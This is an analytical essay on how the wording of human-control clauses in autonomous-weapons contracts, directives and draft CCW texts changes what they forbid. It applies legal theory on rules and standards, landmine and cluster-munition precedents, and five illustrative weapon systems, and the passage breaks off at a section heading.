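# How the Wording of Human-Control Requirements Changes What AI Weapons Constraints Forbid

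## What a human-control requirement says, and five systems to test it on

A human-control requirement is a clause that makes the use of a weapon or an AI system depend on human control, judgment, approval or supervision. Such clauses appear in contracts between armed forces and AI companies, in defence ministries' internal directives, and in drafts of a treaty on autonomous weapon systems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) defines these systems as weapons "capable of selecting and applying force to targets without human intervention". Most governments agree that people should keep some role in the use of these weapons, but they disagree about how to word the requirement. Small differences in wording change which weapons a clause forbids.

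A minister could present either "A person must approve every attack" or "A person must approve every use of the weapon" to parliament as a guarantee that humans stay in control, but the two clauses can forbid different things. Suppose an officer approves the launch of a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors find something that fits a description its crew loaded beforehand. Twenty minutes later, it dives on a vehicle that nobody on the officer's side has ever seen. The first clause forbids this because no person approved the attack on that vehicle, while the second permits it because the officer approved the use of the weapon at launch.

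Besides what they forbid, clauses differ in whether an outsider can check compliance and whether a party can comply on paper without changing anything in practice. They also differ in whether their wording keeps its meaning when the party bound by it wants it to mean less.

### How a weapon selects and engages a target

Before launch, people load a target profile into the weapon, which is the set of sensor readings it will treat as a target. A profile might be the heat and outline of a tank, the frequency of an enemy radar, or the speed and course of an incoming missile. Once someone activates the weapon, its software searches the sensor readings for objects that fit the profile (identification). It picks one (selection), then aims and fires, or flies into it (engagement). *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research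 service, reports the prevailing view that a weapon is autonomous if it performs these functions itself after activation, with no person directly steering or confirming each attack.

The person who activates such a weapon chooses a description of the target, and the weapon's sensors later detect an object that fits it. So an official who says that "a human chose the target" may mean only that a human chose the description. Much of the argument over human control depends on this distinction.

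People in the field call the sequence from detection to strike a loop. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot strike until that person acts, and "on the loop" if the weapon will strike by itself unless that person, who is watching, stops it. Being on the loop gives the person little control without enough time to react and a working data link. Being in the loop can also give little control, because the software may have done all the identifying and selecting of targets before the person acts.

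International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies alongside any control clause, however the clause is worded. Three of its duties recur in nearly every text on the subject. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less harmful means, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

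Some of these duties are easier to build into a target profile than others. Engineers can encode part of distinction, because a tank is a military object almost anywhere. Proportionality is harder because it depends on the place and time of the attack, and the duty to call off an attack requires that a person or system can still notice a reason to do so. The Deutscher Bundestag paper accepts that people can weigh some of this beforehand but sees legal and ethical problems with decisions that must be made in the specific situation. The United States holds that IHL already requires human judgment on all three duties, so a separate control standard is unnecessary.

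### Contracts, directives and the drafts from Geneva

A contract between a company and a government agency binds those two parties, and either can refuse to perform, end the agreement or go to court. Outsiders generally cannot, and may never read the text. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed a clause of this kind. The Pentagon resisted Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use."

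A national directive is an order from a ministry to its own staff. The best-known example is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis on the law-of-war site of the US military academy at West Point, the directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department itself enforces the directive and can rewrite it.

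States negotiate treaties, which bind the states that join. Each state's own commanders and courts do most of the enforcement, and other states can do little beyond protest. Treaties affect manufacturers mostly indirectly. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the current UN text places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions.

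That text comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they told their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they created a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the expert group). Despite its name, the group is made up of state delegations, which negotiate texts and adopt them by consensus. A single state can therefore hold up a sentence, and a phrase that each delegation can interpret in its own way is the most likely to be adopted.

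From 2024 to 2026 the expert group's task was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", meaning the contents of an agreement that might or might not become a treaty. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the result "significantly watered down" and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes, but noted that it still affirms the need for human control and judgment. By then 76 states wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The CCW's review conference in November did not agree to such negotiations, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to US and Russian opposition. It agreed to more talks, which aim at regulation by 2028 according to Geo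 News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The Geneva wordings are therefore still proposals, and whether the eventual measures will be legally binding remains open, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

### The parts of a clause

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the expert group's negotiators had before them in December 2025, is a convenient example (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems). Its central sentence states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of such weapons to comply with international law, particularly IHL. This sentence and the text around it can be divided into seven parts.

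The trigger definition determines which systems the requirement covers. The December draft defines them as a combination of weapons and other components that can perform all three functions (identification, selection and engagement) "without intervention by a human operator". States hold competing definitions, and the choice matters because the requirement does not apply to a system outside the definition, however little its operators contribute.

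The next part is the core phrase, which names the human contribution. Here it is "context-appropriate human judgement and control"; rival texts use "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". Delegations argue hard over this wording. The Lieber Institute reports that at the March 2026 session the United States rejected the term "human control" altogether and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". A restriction can also do without a core phrase. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly, a limit on targets that does not depend on what "control" means.

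A human-control requirement can apply to the weapon, its effects, or the decision to use force, and a person can control one of these without controlling the others. An operator who can steer and recall a drone controls the weapon. If a crew fires a missile into an empty stretch of sea and cannot recall it, the crew controls the effects through its choice of place but has no further control over the missile. The December draft applies to "use and effects", so it could allow the missile. The US directive requires the weapon's design to allow for human judgment over the use of force. On that wording alone, a weapon would comply even if its commander had the chance to exercise judgment and did not take it, although the commander might still be in breach of other rules.

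Requirements can also differ in when people exercise control: before launch, by fixing targets, area and duration; during the mission, by supervising; or at the strike itself. More than 70 states wanted human control throughout the weapon's life cycle, starting with design, but the final report dropped its references to design and development, as Human Rights Watch points out. The December draft combines several moments. One of its measures is that operators can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism such as self-destruction. So a munition that nobody can switch off would satisfy that measure as long as it destroys itself at the end of its flight.

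Whether any of this is a duty depends on the verb, because "must" creates an obligation while "should" only makes a recommendation. In the December draft, human judgment and control "is needed", which states a necessity but leaves it unclear who has to do what. The draft then lists measures that states "should" take, including limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Elsewhere it uses much firmer language ("It is prohibited"), for instance about weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A state could therefore ignore the numerical limits without breaching anything, provided it could argue that it had anticipated the effects.

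Exceptions exclude systems or situations that the requirement would otherwise cover. The December draft leaves open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming them. National directives can exempt whole classes of weapon or let a senior official waive the requirement.

The last part, which the text often omits, is who interprets the clause. On the day the expert group adopted its report, Türkiye put on record, according to the United Nations transcript, its reading that "must" only restates obligations each state already has and that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". Later that month, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting that states should decide for themselves on the forms and methods of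 control. Austria warned the same meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Without a court or inspectorate to settle the matter, each state would decide for itself anyway. A judge may eventually interpret a contract, but the ministry that wrote a directive interprets it in the first instance.

### Five test systems

Abstract wordings are easier to judge against particular weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists four workshops during the final session in Geneva where delegates could work through battlefield scenarios and the legal questions they raise. The five illustrative systems below resemble ones that exist or that armed forces could plausibly build, but none is a particular product.

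System A is a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode. Radar detects a missile seconds from impact, and the gun fires at whatever matches the speed and course of an incoming weapon. The crew switched the mode on and can switch it off, but has no time to assess individual missiles. Similar land-based defences, such as Germany's MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome, have drawn little objection in international talks. Wording that forbids System A will probably lose the support of most navies.

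System B is a loitering munition that spends 30 minutes searching 50 square kilometres for a class of vehicle. Its crew chooses the class, the area and the time, and the munition's sensors determine which vehicle it attacks. In half an hour, a bus could park beside that vehicle. Real systems can stay up far longer. Israel's Harpy NG can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours.

System C is a drone whose operator picks out one vehicle on a video feed. Its software then flies the last two kilometres without a link, perhaps because of jamming. At 100 kilometres per hour that takes 72 seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack. In September 2026 the expert group's chair drew a distinction that separates System B from System C. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a particular formation identified by personnel counts as their choice of target, but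 a class of targets does not if the system determines the object within it.

System D is decision-support software that proposes people as targets but does not release weapons. An officer approves each name in about 20 seconds, or roughly 180 people an hour. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* separates AI that assists a human operator from AI that can respond to objects by itself, and D seems to fall on the assisting side. The 20-second figure comes from accounts of Lavender, the Israeli system in the Gaza war, where the Lieber Institute describes approvals as frequently little more than a rubber stamp.

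System E is an agent built on a language model, meaning a program that carries out a multi-step task without instructions for each step. A commander approves a plan once. The agent then reads incoming reports and assigns drones to targets under that plan for as long as it runs. It is hard to say where the weapon begins and ends here. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises this difficulty for networks of sensors, "deciders" and weapons, in which the components that find, validate and strike a target may change with the circumstances. Türkiye's September statement is also relevant to E because it leaves room for autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human authorised earlier.

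The two clauses about the loitering munition sort the five systems as follows.

| System | "A person must approve every attack" | "A person must approve every use of the weapon" |
|---|---|---|
| A. Ship's gun | Forbids automatic mode | Permits: the crew switched it on |
| B. Loitering munition | Forbids | Permits: an officer ordered the launch |
| C. Drone without a link | Permits: the operator picked the vehicle | Permits |
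| D. Target list | Permits: an officer approved each name | Permits |
| E. Assigning agent | Unclear: does approving a plan approve each attack under it? | Permits, if carrying out the plan is one "use" |

The clause about attacks is the stricter one, but it forbids the ship's gun, which hardly anyone objects to, and allows the target list with its 20-second approvals. It covers the agent only if someone other than the commander decides what counts as approving an attack.

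## Precise rules and open standards: what each costs and who fills the gaps

A clause that requires a person to approve every attack leaves open whether a commander who approves System E's plan on Monday has also approved the drone strike that follows on Wednesday. The drafters could settle this in advance or leave it to whoever applies the clause. Lawyers have compared these two approaches for decades, mostly with courts and government agencies in mind. Much of what they found applies to weapons, but they usually assumed that a court would fill the gaps.

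The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in a 1958 essay why such gaps arise, using the example of a park that bans vehicles. A car is plainly a vehicle, and Hart called settled cases like this the core of the word's meaning. Roller skates and toy cars belong to the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the word applies, so whoever decides must consider something else, such as the purpose of the ban. In the clause about attacks, an officer's approval of a strike on one particular tank is in the core, while the commander's Monday approval is in the penumbra.

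Drafters can shrink the penumbra by writing a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, or accept a large one by writing a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers decide what the law requires before anyone acts or leave that to be decided afterwards. Kaplow treats detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be one line long or fill a book of tables.

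Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, argues that the language of a rule can restrict the person who decides, and that sometimes it should. A limit of "fewer than ten", for example, does not let that person accept twelve. Schauer rejects the sceptical view that, because a clever lawyer can argue about any word, the choice of words hardly matters.

### Arguments that come in pairs

American judges have disagreed over whether drivers at railway crossings should face a precise rule or an open standard. In 1927 Justice Holmes held that a driver who cannot see the track must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later Justice Cardozo required only reasonable caution, because getting out can be useless or even dangerous. *Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985) uses the crossing as an example of a dispute in which each argument for one side has a stock reply from the other. *The Justices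 of Rules and Standards* (Sullivan, 1992) traces the same paired arguments through the US Supreme Court. Rules treat like cases alike and restrain judges, while standards let judges consider differences between cases that a rule would treat as the same. If the arguments are this evenly matched in the abstract, the choice has to depend on who will apply the words, how often, and how much harm a mistake would do.

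Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* compares three rules for when airline pilots must stop flying. The first bars anyone past their sixtieth birthday, as the US aviation regulator had done since 1959. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third bars anyone who falls into certain cells of a long set of tables combining age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other factors.

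Diver judges these wordings on transparency, accessibility and congruence. A transparent wording means the same thing to every reader, an accessible one is easy to apply, and a congruent one produces the results its author wanted. The birthday rule is transparent but grounds many safe pilots. The risk standard looks congruent, but people will read it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

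Fixing one fault tends to introduce another. If the regulator exempts healthy pilots over 60, it must define "healthy", which raises the same choice of wording again. Diver thinks that adding a list of factors to the risk standard changes little unless someone specifies what each factor means or how much weight it carries. The December 2025 draft from Geneva has this weakness because it names the kinds of limit states should set but gives no values for them.

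### What a rule and a standard cost

Invented numbers can illustrate Kaplow's comparison. Suppose a rule costs 1,000 units to write, because its drafters must study the cases and agree on a line, and 1 unit per use. A standard costs 100 units to write and 10 per use, because users must work out what it requires each time. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 1,000 + *n* and the standard 100 + 10*n*. Both total 1,100 after 100 uses, and the rule is cheaper from then on. After 10,000 uses, the rule has cost 11,000 and the standard 100,100.

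By this arithmetic, a rule suits System D better, because an officer who approves 180 names an hour reaches the hundredth use in 33 minutes. A ministry decides much less often whether to field a new class of weapon, and each decision raises many issues at once, so a standard may well take less work there. Diver finds the same pattern in ordinary administration, where agencies tend to write looser wording for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct.

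The calculation so far leaves out mistakes. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer once in ten uses and each wrong answer costs 100. Its average cost per use then rises from 1 to 11, so a standard that people apply without error at 10 per use stays cheaper however often it is used. In targeting, a wrong answer can mean an attack on a bus full of passengers, so the harm from errors will usually far exceed the cost of drafting. But vague wording causes errors too. Diver describes a choice between errors of misspecification, where the drafter drew the line in the wrong place, and errors of misapplication, where the user misread an open phrase. Which is worse depends on who the user is.

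### When the party bound by a standard applies it

In the domestic setting Kaplow has in mind, a court eventually decides what reasonable care required. Its judgment guides later drivers, so over time the standard becomes more like a rule and easier to apply. Wars seldom produce such judgments. International humanitarian law contains both rules and standards, as Amichai Cohen set out in *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2008). The ban on blinding lasers is close to a rule, and proportionality is a standard. Armed forces apply proportionality every day, and courts almost never review the result.

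One court did try to supply a number, but it was overturned on appeal. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over the shelling of Knin and other towns in August 1995. In 2011 the trial judges accepted that shells landing within 200 metres of a military objective had been aimed at it, and treated those that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeals judges rejected the 200-metre line because nothing in the evidence supported it. They acquitted Gotovina and gave artillery officers no other figure to work with.

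A committee advising that tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian harm the same way. It proposed asking what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. That test is workable, but it judges commanders by the standards of their own profession.

The earlier arithmetic changes if nobody reviews the result. An armed force that interprets a standard for itself might spend 2 units per use instead of 10, since no judge will ask to see its reasoning. The standard then takes fewer units in total than a rule for the first 900 uses rather than the first 100. This isn't a real saving, because the missing 8 units are the thinking that the standard was supposed to require. Outsiders also lack the armed force's information, so if it reports that 20 seconds per name was all the time its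 officers had, hardly any of them can show that five minutes would have been feasible.

According to Diver, negotiators keep choosing standards because agreement gets harder as a group grows and its members' values diverge. Diver argues that large bodies therefore prefer formulas that leave most questions open, and expects this effect to be especially strong when fewer people work out the details later. The CCW is close to an extreme case, because its many parties need consensus and each state then works out the details alone. An open formula such as "context-appropriate" is roughly what one would expect from such a body.

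Yet Diver also argues for highly transparent wording where violations are easy to hide, as with overfishing or the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. Strikes in a war zone are at least as easy to hide. So the conditions facing negotiators in Geneva make a precise text both valuable and unlikely.

In Diver's account, an agency's instructions to its own staff can be looser than its rules for the public because the staff share training and work under supervision. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is therefore less surprising in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon addresses to its own people, than it would be in a treaty between rivals, though how well the phrase works in the directive depends on the supervision.

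### One adverb in two mine treaties

Two landmine treaties show how much a single word can change. CCW Amended Protocol II (1996) restricts anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The Mine Ban Treaty (1997) prohibits anti-personnel mines and drops "primarily" from the definition.

Suppose either a truck or a person on foot can set off a mine. Under the 1996 wording, its owner can claim that the mine is primarily meant for trucks, and an outsider would need to know how the designers ranked its purposes to refute this. Under the 1997 wording, that ranking is irrelevant. If the design lets a person set off the mine, there is a strong case that the treaty bans it, whatever else the mine is for.

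"Designed" is still ambiguous. It can refer to what the designer intended or to how the finished mine behaves, and parties to the Mine Ban Treaty disagree about anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or other sensitive fuses that a person could trigger by accident. Under an exception in the treaty, a mine designed for vehicles does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it carries an anti-handling device, which explodes if someone tampers with it. Some states that worried about losing such mines had explained "primarily" in the earlier protocol as a way of protecting them. The 1997 drafters addressed the same concern with a specific exception, which leaves less room for other uses than an adverb that loosens the whole definition.

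Like any precise rule, this one covers some cases that do little of the harm it was meant to prevent (over-inclusion) and leaves out others that do a good deal of it (under-inclusion). For example, it bans a mine that sits inside a fenced and guarded field and switches itself off after a few days, but allows an anti-vehicle mine that can destroy a bus.

The definition also works as a human-control requirement, although its drafters did not present it as one. States parties may use a Claymore, a directional mine that sprays steel balls, if a soldier fires it on command, but not if a tripwire sets it off. The test is what triggers the explosion, so nobody has to decide whether the soldier's judgment was appropriate or meaningful.

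### Counting submunitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, goes further and uses numbers. It bans munitions that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, because these weapons cover wide areas and leave duds that kill people for years afterwards. Article 2(2)(c) then excludes a munition from the definition if it meets all of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
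- each of them weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS artillery shells fall within the exclusion. Each releases two submunitions, which scan the ground as they descend and fire at a vehicle that fits their target profile. Both shells existed before the negotiations, and governments that owned such weapons pressed for an exclusion that would cover them.

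Other weapons met some of the conditions but not all of them. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it releases 40 warheads from ten canisters. Human Rights Watch later found unexploded warheads of this type in Yemen, which suggests that the limit on numbers was not arbitrary. Britain's M73 submunition came in rockets that held nine each, just under the limit, though a pod of 19 rockets could release 171 submunitions. A weapon must meet every condition, and the M73 had no sensor to find a target, so it did not qualify and Britain withdrew it in 2008.

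The pod also shows that the count is weak because the ceiling applies to each munition rather than to the whole attack. A battery that fires 50 BONUS shells releases 100 submunitions without breaching it. Anyone who proposes to cap an autonomous weapon's area, duration or number of attacks will also have to decide what unit the cap applies to.

The condition about sensing is striking for human control because it requires the submunition to find its own target. No person chooses which vehicle a BONUS submunition or System B hits, although BONUS searches a far smaller area (up to 32,000 square metres, against 50 square kilometres). In 2008 the negotiators wanted fewer duds and fewer stray explosions, and a sensor helped with both. The expert group is now trying to limit the capability that the convention made a condition of legality. A rule written for one purpose can serve a later one badly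 even when everybody obeys it.

### Designing around the words

Parties may also read a rule with the aim of getting around it. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this creative compliance, in which people keep to the letter of a law while defeating its policy. They exploit gaps, exemptions and rigid thresholds. When Britain began to charge national insurance on bonuses paid in commodities traded on a recognised exchange, some employers switched to paying in fine wine, which was easy to sell but not traded on such an exchange.

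McBarnet's main example concerns the word "control". British company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. Under the 1985 definition, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled the composition of its board. So a company would take exactly half the shares in another company, let its bank take the other half, and appoint half the directors. The directors it appointed had two votes each, so it won every board vote without controlling who sat on the board.

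Parliament replaced this test in 1989 with a broader one based on control in substance. Companies responded by forming 50-50 joint ventures in which each partner argued that neither was in control. The precise test and the open one both failed, but to get around the open one, companies had to argue about what "control" meant as well as rearrange shares.

A weapons maker could treat a control clause in the same way. Suppose a treaty banned System B but allowed System C because its operator picks out one vehicle. The maker could have the operator mark a vehicle on a photograph before launch, which would formally count as choosing a target, but set the matching software so loosely that it would accept any similar vehicle. Kaplow (1997) recognises in *General Characteristics of Rules* that, in general, a simple command invites complicated schemes to get round it.

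Bankers gave McBarnet unusually frank accounts of the attitude behind such schemes. In *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet 2010), which draws on some 25 years of research, one banking lawyer describes how a new product is designed. First the traders ask what clients want, then come the pricing models, and then the question "what legal hurdles are there?" McBarnet concludes that a business will look for a way round any regulation it meets.

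The comparison between armed forces and banks has limits, because commanders have their own reasons to keep control of a weapon, starting with the safety of nearby troops. Creative compliance is probably likely mainly where control means giving up something the force badly wants, such as speed or the ability to keep attacking after the enemy jams the link.

### What standards do better

The same research provides the best argument for open wording. A designer can aim for 49 per cent or nine submunitions, but cannot aim just short of "unreasonable" without knowing where a judge will draw the line. David Tweedie, who chaired Britain's Accounting Standards Board, compared its new regime of principles to a cross-eyed javelin thrower at the Olympics, who may not win but keeps the crowd on edge. Companies that cannot predict how a principle will be applied may stay further from the limit.

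Standards also adapt better to new technology. A rule about "munitions" that search for longer than a set time would not cover System E, where a language model assigns targets and the drones only fly to them. The US directive's phrase dates from 2012, long before anyone built such agents, but one can still ask whether System E leaves its commander an appropriate level of judgment. Precise rules can also prohibit weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban. A duty to approve every attack outlaws the automatic mode of System A, while a standard leaves room to consider that the incoming missile is seconds away and the sea around the ship is empty.

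These advantages depend on someone being willing to enforce the standard. In 1991, Britain set up a panel with power to override technical compliance if a company's accounts were not "true and fair". McBarnet found that ten years later the panel had never used the power for that purpose, because it feared losing in court and thought the instrument too blunt. Meanwhile, companies treated each unchallenged practice as accepted by the authorities.

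Principles also tend to turn back into rules. People ask for guidance, the guidance contains examples, and the examples become the new thresholds. In one tax case, the judges remarked that a circle of self-cancelling deals had no business purpose and was "all over by lunch". Later schemes took longer and included a business purpose, which was recorded in the minutes. An armed force that has to show real human judgment could similarly add a box to System D's approval screen for the officer to enter a reason.

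### Verifiable, gameable, durable

These failures call for different tests. A wording is verifiable if someone other than the party bound by it could tell from available evidence whether that party complied. Verifiability requires more than Diver's transparency. Everyone understands "a person must approve every attack", but only someone with the weapon's logs can check whether it was followed.

A wording is gameable if a party can satisfy its letter while doing what its drafters meant to prevent, as the companies did with their boards of directors. It is durable if it keeps its meaning after a party adopts a convenient reading or changes the law that the wording refers to. In domestic law, courts provide much of this durability, and without them it depends more on the wording itself.

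| Wording | Verifiable? | Gameable? | Durable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than ten" submunitions | Yes, by opening a shell | Yes, by firing more shells | Yes |
| "Designed" to be exploded by a person | Largely, by testing the fuse | Somewhat, through sensitive anti-vehicle fuses | Largely |
| "Primarily designed" | Hardly: it depends on how the maker ranks its purposes | Yes, by adding a use against vehicles | No |
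| "A person must approve every attack" | Only with access to the logs | Yes, with 20-second approvals | Partly: "attack" can stretch to a whole plan |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | No | Little need to, since the party decides what is appropriate | No |

A rule based on the number of submunitions is verifiable and durable, but it can still be gamed. When Lithuania wanted the option of using cluster munitions, it could not reinterpret the number ten. It had to give formal notice and openly leave the convention, which it did in March 2025. A looser text might have let Lithuania reinterpret the rule instead, as the United States did in 1985 when it reinterpreted the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to permit tests it had previously treated as banned.

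Drafters who strengthen a clause on one test can weaken it on another. If they require System D's approvals to take at least two minutes per name, an inspector can check the timing in the logs, and no party can easily reinterpret "two minutes". But an officer can still comply by waiting two minutes without looking at the evidence. If the drafters require "genuine consideration" instead, that officer is in breach, but an inspector can't tell that from the logs.

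## Which weapons the requirement reaches: definitions, exemptions and waivers

The definition of which systems a requirement covers can matter more than the duty it imposes. For example, a two-minute minimum for System D's approvals would have no effect in a treaty that covered only autonomous weapon systems, because System D releases no weapon.

Even a total ban, the strictest possible duty, can forbid very little if it defines the weapons narrowly. A ban on every weapon that can pick and attack a target unaided outlaws the automatic ship's gun (System A) and the loitering munition (System B). If the ban covers only weapons that nobody can switch off, that kill regardless of the target and that teach themselves new abilities, both stay legal, along with almost anything else an armed force would want to buy. China has proposed something close to this second version. The expert group in Geneva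 combined a broad description of the weapons with fairly soft duties. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also starts from a broad definition, but it exempts several classes of weapon from its strictest procedure and lets one official waive that procedure for the rest.

### The description adopted in Geneva

Paragraph 25 of the report that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" these weapons, but diplomats prefer the word "characterization", which signals a working description. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 31 August meeting, Pakistan stressed that the paragraph by itself neither prohibits nor permits anything. But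 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the paragraph the foundation for all the provisions that follow and urged states not to narrow it.

According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations not to discuss the paragraph yet because its wording might still change. Only a day and a half of talks remained. EJIL: Talk! quotes the main sentence that emerged. The table compares that sentence with the December 2025 draft and adds the rules on target choice in subparagraph (a), which delegates and the chair discussed during the final week.

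| Element | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| What holds the parts together | "functionally integrated combination" | "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Effect on people | Not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| What is missing | Intervention "by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | Intervention "by a human being operating the system" |
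| Human choices that leave the system covered | Setting the parameters of the target | Determining a set of potential targets or their characteristics |
| Human choices that take the system out | None listed | Determining the specific target or "specific group of targets" |

### What a system is capable of doing

The United Nations transcript of 4 September records several understandings that the chair read out before the adoption. One is that "is capable of" governs everything after it, so neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function matters. The chair noted that the group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them. This wording avoids the weakness of "primarily designed" in the 1996 landmine protocol. A navy cannot take System A out of the description by calling its automatic mode an emergency back-up.

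An inspector with access to a weapon could test what it is capable of, but a software update can change that. If the maker of System C's drone sends out an update that lets the drone attack any vehicle similar to the one its operator picked, the drone can do what System B does. Paragraph 25 does not settle whether an update that the maker has written but not yet installed counts as a capability, so an armed force could keep such an update ready while maintaining that it owns no autonomous weapons.

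The paragraph also requires a system to perform three functions. The provisional text of November 2024, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), was looser because it joined the first two with "and/or", so a system needed to perform only one of them. Each additional required function gives a party another way to argue that its weapon does not qualify.

Delegates had the most trouble with the word "identify". In *Make It or Break It*, an account of the group's September 2025 session, Varella (2025) reports that some took it to mean drawing up a target profile, while others took it to mean recognising an object in the field that matches one. Under the first meaning, the definition would cover only weapons that can draw up their own target profiles. That would exclude System B, whose crew loads the class of vehicle beforehand, and many of the weapons that prompted the talks. The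 chair's closing explanation fits the second meaning, because it covers systems that determine which objects to identify within a category that people chose.

South Africa made a late proposal to say "positively identify", hoping to add certainty and reliability, but the adopted sentence does not include "positively". The word would be sensible in a rule about how well weapons must perform. In a definition, it would perversely exclude any munition too crude to identify anything positively, and so exempt that munition from every safeguard attached to the definition.

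"Selecting" is also hard to apply, because people and machines share the work. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the weapon's part with NATO's targeting process, in which staff narrow a large pool of candidates through repeated political, military and legal filters. System B's crew narrows the pool from everything in the area to one class of vehicle, and the munition picks one vehicle from that class. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. A definition should therefore depend more on who does which part than on whether "and" or "or" joins the verbs.

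The phrase about loss of life comes from a dispute that has lasted about a decade. Varella lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that wanted to keep the word "lethal". Opponents replied that lethality is an effect of using a weapon and that IHL does not classify weapons by it. On 31 August Russia argued that without such a phrase the text would cover attacks that only damage infrastructure, which in its view went beyond the group's mandate.

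Taken literally, "results in loss of life" could exempt a munition that seeks out unattended radars. The chair's understandings mostly prevent this. The main sentence and subparagraph (b), which deals with effects, form a single package, so a system that can cause loss of life remains covered whenever someone uses it. Almost any explosive warhead can kill a person near the target, so the phrase probably excludes few weapons. System A is covered if its gun can shoot down an aircraft with a pilot on board, while a drone that catches other drones in a net probably isn't covered.

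### When a person intervenes

The December draft referred to human intervention during the three tasks themselves. The adopted sentence no longer specifies this timing, so a determined lawyer could argue that System B's crew intervened by launching it. The American definition prevents this argument because it covers what a weapon can do "once activated" and without "further" intervention. Italy described the weapons in much the same terms on 31 August, but the main sentence of paragraph 25 contains neither expression. Subparagraph (a) solves most of this problem, since a weapon can still meet the description when people have determined a set of potential targets.

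Supervision does not remove a weapon from the requirement's scope either. System A's crew can stop the gun, but the gun can fire without them. System D is different because nothing happens until an officer approves a name. Paragraph 25 treats a 20-second approval the same as a 20-minute one.

This gives manufacturers an incentive to add a confirmation button. Suppose the maker of System B requires an operator to confirm each dive, and the operator sees a blurred image for three seconds and always confirms. The risk to passengers on a nearby bus is little changed, but the munition now has a good claim to fall outside the description and avoid any limits on area and duration that apply to autonomous weapons. The chair's reading offers some protection, because if the crew can turn the confirmation off in a settings menu, the munition is still capable of attacking without it.

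### Which parts belong to the system

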